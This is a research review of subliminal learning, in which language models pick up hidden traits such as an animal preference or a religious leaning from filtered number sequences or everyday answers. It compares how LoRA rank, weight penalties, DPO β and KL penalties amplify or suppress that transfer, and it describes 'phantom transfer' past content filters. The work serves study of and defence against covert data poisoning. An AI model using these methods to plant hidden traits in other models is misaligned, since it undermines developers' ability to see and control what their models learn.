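In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. Insecure code and bad medical advice, by contrast, look wrong to anyone who checks them. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on number sequences from a model with a preference for cats developed the same preference, though the data never mentioned cats. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that regularization often strengthened such side effects, even though it limits how freely training can change a model. But Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, found that a KL penalty removed most of the effect.

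### How numbers can carry a preference for cats

Feng and colleagues used a Qwen 2.5 chat model with 7 billion weights as both teacher and student. A system prompt told the teacher that it loved cats, and the teacher then continued short lists of numbers. The researchers discarded any completion that contained anything other than numbers. The student, which was the same model without the system prompt, was trained on the remaining sequences with ordinary SFT. The researchers then asked the student for its favorite animal in 50 different ways.

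In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. On this account, a student can match those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. When the researchers reset the student's activations along the learned direction to their original values, more than half of the effect disappeared.

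The trait can depend heavily on the system prompt used in training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the default system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with an empty one, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

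### LoRA rank and the amount of data

With 25,800 sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, while a student with a rank-1 LoRA update named them 87% of the time. Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none with full fine-tuning, but they used the same learning rate for every rank, and low ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256.

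More data made the differences between ranks much smaller. With 500,000 sequences, every rank and full fine-tuning transferred the trait strongly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that rank also had little effect in a model that handles images as well as text. With 100,000 sequences, the average gain in the log-probability of the trait answer was 3.87 nats at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256.

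The 87% came from tuning that favored transfer, so it shows how strong the effect can get rather than its usual strength. For each rank, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest trait among students that still wrote coherently. A developer would more likely choose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out sequences. When the rate was chosen that way, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank.

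### Penalties on the weights

If low rank strengthens transfer by limiting the update, a penalty on a high-rank update should strengthen it too. Feng and colleagues tested this on 10,000 cat sequences by shrinking the entries of LoRA's two thin matrices after every training step. The L2 version shrinks each entry in proportion to its size, and the L1 version shrinks each entry by a fixed amount.

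They also tested "phantom transfer", in which a teacher with a hidden preference, here for Catholicism, answers everyday requests instead of continuing numbers. Filters remove answers that refer to the preference, though some subtle hints remain. In this setting they also penalized distance from the pretrained weights during full fine-tuning, using L2-SP for the L2 penalty. Effective rank in the table estimates how many directions the weight change is spread over.

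| Setting | Student | Penalty | Effective rank | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat numbers | LoRA rank 8 | None | 4.3 | 62% |
| Cat numbers | LoRA rank 128 | None | 36.6 | 0% |
| Cat numbers | LoRA rank 128 | L2 | 1.4 | 78% |
| Cat numbers | LoRA rank 256 | L2 | 1.6 | 79% |
| Cat numbers | LoRA rank 256 | L1 | 44.8 | 71% |
| Catholicism | LoRA rank 256 | None | 9.0 | 26% |
| Catholicism | LoRA rank 256 | L2 | 1.1 | 52% |
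| Catholicism | Full fine-tuning | None | 1,010 | 14% |
| Catholicism | Full fine-tuning | L2-SP | 1,025 | 21% |
| Catholicism | Full fine-tuning | L1 distance | 1,243 | 19% |

A rank-256 student also barely acquired the cat preference when trained without a penalty. With either penalty, it acquired the preference at least as strongly as the rank-8 student.

L2-SP had a much smaller effect. Each rate in the Catholicism rows comes from about 400 answers, so sampling error alone gives the seven-point rise a standard error of about 2.7 points. The researchers reported results for the penalty strength that gave the most transfer, which exaggerates any increase. The rise is therefore weak evidence that L2-SP amplifies hidden traits. They did not report L2-SP results for number sequences.

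A difference between the two L2 penalties may explain the gap. For a given weight change BA, the smallest possible value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is the sum of the change's singular values, which are its sizes along its independent directions. The L2-SP penalty is half the sum of their squares. A change of size 1 in a single direction has a penalty of 1 on the LoRA matrices and 0.5 under L2-SP. If the same total length is split equally between two perpendicular directions, each has size 0.71. The L2-SP penalty is still 0.5, but the penalty on the LoRA matrices rises to 1.41.

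Shrinking LoRA's matrices therefore favors changes in few directions, while L2-SP does not. The effective ranks in the table fit this, although the match with the formula is only approximate because the shrinking happens outside the optimizer's own update. Transfer doesn't require a low effective rank, though. The L1-penalized student at rank 256 had an effective rank of 44.8, and a student fully fine-tuned on a million owl sequences had an effective rank of about 1,940 and named owls 86% of the time.

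### Did the regularized students stay closer?

Feng and colleagues do not report the students' weight distance or KL divergence from the starting model. Effective rank measures how many directions a weight change spreads across, not how large it is. Low-rank students also trained at higher learning rates, so they could have moved further than the unregularized ones.

On questions about animals, however, we can estimate the minimum change in outputs. Yanagisawa and colleagues measured a 1.7% probability of "cat" for the same starting model. Going from 1.7% to the penalized rank-128 student's 78% takes a reverse KL of at least 2.7 nats. For the unpenalized student, at 0%, the minimum is only about 0.02 nats. The unpenalized student may have changed in other ways, but the weight penalty led to a larger change in the preference for cats, which a developer would want to leave alone.

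### A larger β in preference training

Feng and colleagues also studied logit-linear selection, which selects examples from an ordinary preference dataset rather than generating new data. It scores each pair of answers by how much a system prompt about loving owls shifts a model toward the preferred answer. A student then trains with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs.

In DPO, β sets the strength of a KL penalty toward the reference model. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 made students of every rank write more stories containing owls. At β = 0.02, students either barely acquired this trait or lost coherence. At β = 0.64, some or all of the increase in owl stories disappeared, even though the students kept getting better at ranking held-out pairs.

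Training stability could explain this more than closeness does. With β = 0.16, the slope of the DPO loss falls by about half once the preferred answer has gained 6 nats on the rejected one. With β = 0.02, the same drop takes about 50 nats, so training keeps changing the student long after it has learned the preference. Feng and colleagues excluded learning rates at which the stories became incoherent, so a larger β may have helped partly by allowing higher learning rates.

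### Simple solutions and broad traits

Feng and colleagues hypothesize that regularization favors simple solutions and that a general preference is a simple one. A student can fit the teacher's numbers either by memorizing them, which requires more memorization for every new sequence, or by learning the single shift that produced them all. This would explain why new sequences helped more than repetition. High-rank students that made 40 passes over 10,000 sequences still had a weaker preference for cats than students that made two passes over 25,800.

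If the hypothesis is right, more complex traits should need a higher rank. In one test, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. This trait transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, and an analysis of the teacher's update suggested that the trait needs about three directions. But the teacher was itself a rank-8 LoRA model, so the student's best rank might reflect how the researchers built the teacher. Transfer of a letter-counting skill from another teacher showed no clear trend between ranks 1 and 128.

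Research on emergent misalignment supports the same conclusion, since a model can fit flawed data with a smaller weight change by becoming broadly misaligned than by becoming narrowly misaligned. Soligo (2025) trained a narrowly misaligned model by adding a KL penalty on other domains. Limiting weight change can therefore favor a broad trait, while a KL penalty on the right inputs works against it.

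### A KL penalty that starts strong and fades

Yanagisawa and colleagues' "liminal training" adds a forward KL penalty to SFT, computed on each token of the training answers. The penalty's weight is 1 during the first of three epochs and then falls steadily to zero. They tested it with LoRA on five models, using either 7,500 number sequences or up to 1,024 worked solutions to school math problems. The teacher was again the same model with a system prompt about an animal. The table shows changes from the starting model, averaged over 12 animals for numbers and eight for math. Trait gain is the change in the average probability that the model's answer begins with the target animal.

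| Model | Trait gain, numbers: SFT / with KL | Trait gain, math: SFT / with KL | Math accuracy gain: SFT / with KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | −0.2 / 0.1 | 1.07 / 0.03 | 28.7 / 26.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 3.4 / 0.1 | 1.03 / −0.11 | 14.9 / 18.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 9.1 / 0.1 | 0.32 / −0.14 | 12.5 / 13.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.86 / 0.32 | 34.8 / 27.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 2.2 / 0.5 | 13.32 / 4.14 | 23.9 / 25.4 |
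| Average | 3.0 / 0.2 | 3.32 / 0.85 | 23.0 / 22.2 |

These averages understate how much SFT changed the models, because increases and decreases cancel. In the 3-billion-weight Qwen, training on numbers raised the probability of "eagle" by 51 points but lowered that of "elephant" by 21.5, even though the teacher loved elephants. The average absolute change was 9.6 points with SFT and 0.5 with the penalty. The penalty was less effective when Gemma learned math from a wolf-loving teacher. The probability of "wolf" rose from 3% to 57% with SFT and to 23% with the penalty.

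The small loss in math accuracy is only weak evidence that a model can learn new skills under a KL penalty. The teacher and student are the same model, so the student probably learned little new mathematics. Much of the gain may come from learning to put answers in the required format, which the starting model can already do and a KL penalty barely hinders. Kaczér and colleagues used a harder test, arithmetic with swapped operators, and found that a KL penalty blocked learning completely.

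Timing also mattered. In a separate experiment, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen learned from math solutions written in French, and the researchers checked whether it began answering English questions in French:

| KL penalty | French answers | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Full strength, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
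| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

French is plainly visible in the training data, so this isn't subliminal learning, but it does show that an early penalty can prevent a side effect with less downside than a constant one. The percentages of French answers are averages over the whole run, which makes penalties that act early look better. The paper is inconsistent about whether its animal results are also averages or final values. If they are averages, a penalty that only delayed the trait would look better than it is. The plots show most penalized models staying near their starting values throughout, but a longer run might still bring the trait back.

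### Do the two studies conflict?

| | Feng and colleagues | Yanagisawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the penalty limits | Weights, or the preference gap in DPO | Output probabilities on the training answers |
| Training method | SFT or DPO | SFT |
| Learning rate | Chosen for the strongest trait | 0.0002 throughout |
| Strength over time | Follows the learning rate (weights) or constant (β) | Full for one epoch, then fading |
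| Number sequences | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| LoRA rank on numbers | 128 and 256 | 8 |
| Cat preference without a penalty | Nearly absent | Present |

The amounts of data are too similar to explain the opposite results, and the difference in the last row matters more. Feng and colleagues added penalties to students that had not acquired the cat preference, so the rate could hardly fall. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalized students that had often acquired the trait, so the rate could fall much further. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen and cats, SFT raised the probability from 1.7% to 16.6%, and the penalty returned it to 1.7%. The studies don't contradict each other on this model, since Feng and colleagues also found that an unpenalized rank-8 student acquires the trait.

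The kind of penalty probably also matters. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied a student that learns only a vector added to its activations. They treat learning as recovering the teacher's vector from data that is noisy because each training token is a single random draw from the teacher's probabilities. In a direction where the Fisher matrix on number prompts has sensitivity f, training on N tokens eventually recovers the trait's component plus an error with variance 1/(Nf), so the errors are largest in directions that barely affect the numbers. With 500 sequences, the recovered vector was most accurate after 100 updates and then got worse. Each doubling of the data delayed that point.

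We can add penalties to this model. An L2 penalty of strength α multiplies both the trait's component and the error by f/(f + α), the same fraction as in the one-weight formula for L2-SP. A KL penalty of strength λ on the same prompts multiplies both by 1/(1 + λ) in every direction. Suppose N is 10,000 and the trait has a component of 0.1 in each of two directions:

| Sensitivity f | No penalty: trait / typical error | L2 penalty, α = 0.01 | KL penalty, λ = 1 |
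|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 / 0.01 | 0.099 / 0.0099 | 0.05 / 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 / 0.32 | 0.009 / 0.029 | 0.05 / 0.16 |

The L2 penalty removes most of the noise and keeps almost all of the trait in the sensitive direction, whereas the KL penalty weakens both equally. This could explain why penalizing weights can help a trait come through while penalizing outputs suppresses it.

The model leaves a lot out, though. The L2 penalty makes the update cleaner but never increases the trait's component, so it could produce more cat answers only if the noise interfered with the trait. Feng and colleagues tried removing noise after training by keeping only the eight main directions of the unpenalized rank-128 update, but the student then named cats 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not test LoRA or full fine-tuning. Under the model, the trait would also eventually return once a KL penalty had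 faded to zero.

The most informative experiment would compare L2-SP and a KL penalty on the same fully fine-tuned student. It would use between 25,800 and 500,000 cat sequences, enough that an unpenalized student names cats about half the time and a penalty could move the rate either way. Each run would keep its penalty strength constant, and the runs would cover a range of strengths, with learning rates chosen by held-out loss on the numbers. The researchers would measure weight distance, KL on number prompts and KL on ordinary questions, then compare students with equal held-out loss. If L2-SP raised the rate of cat answers and the KL penalty lowered it, the choice of distance would explain the disagreement. If both penalties moved the rate in the same direction, the students' rank, the learning rates or the schedule would be a more likely explanation.
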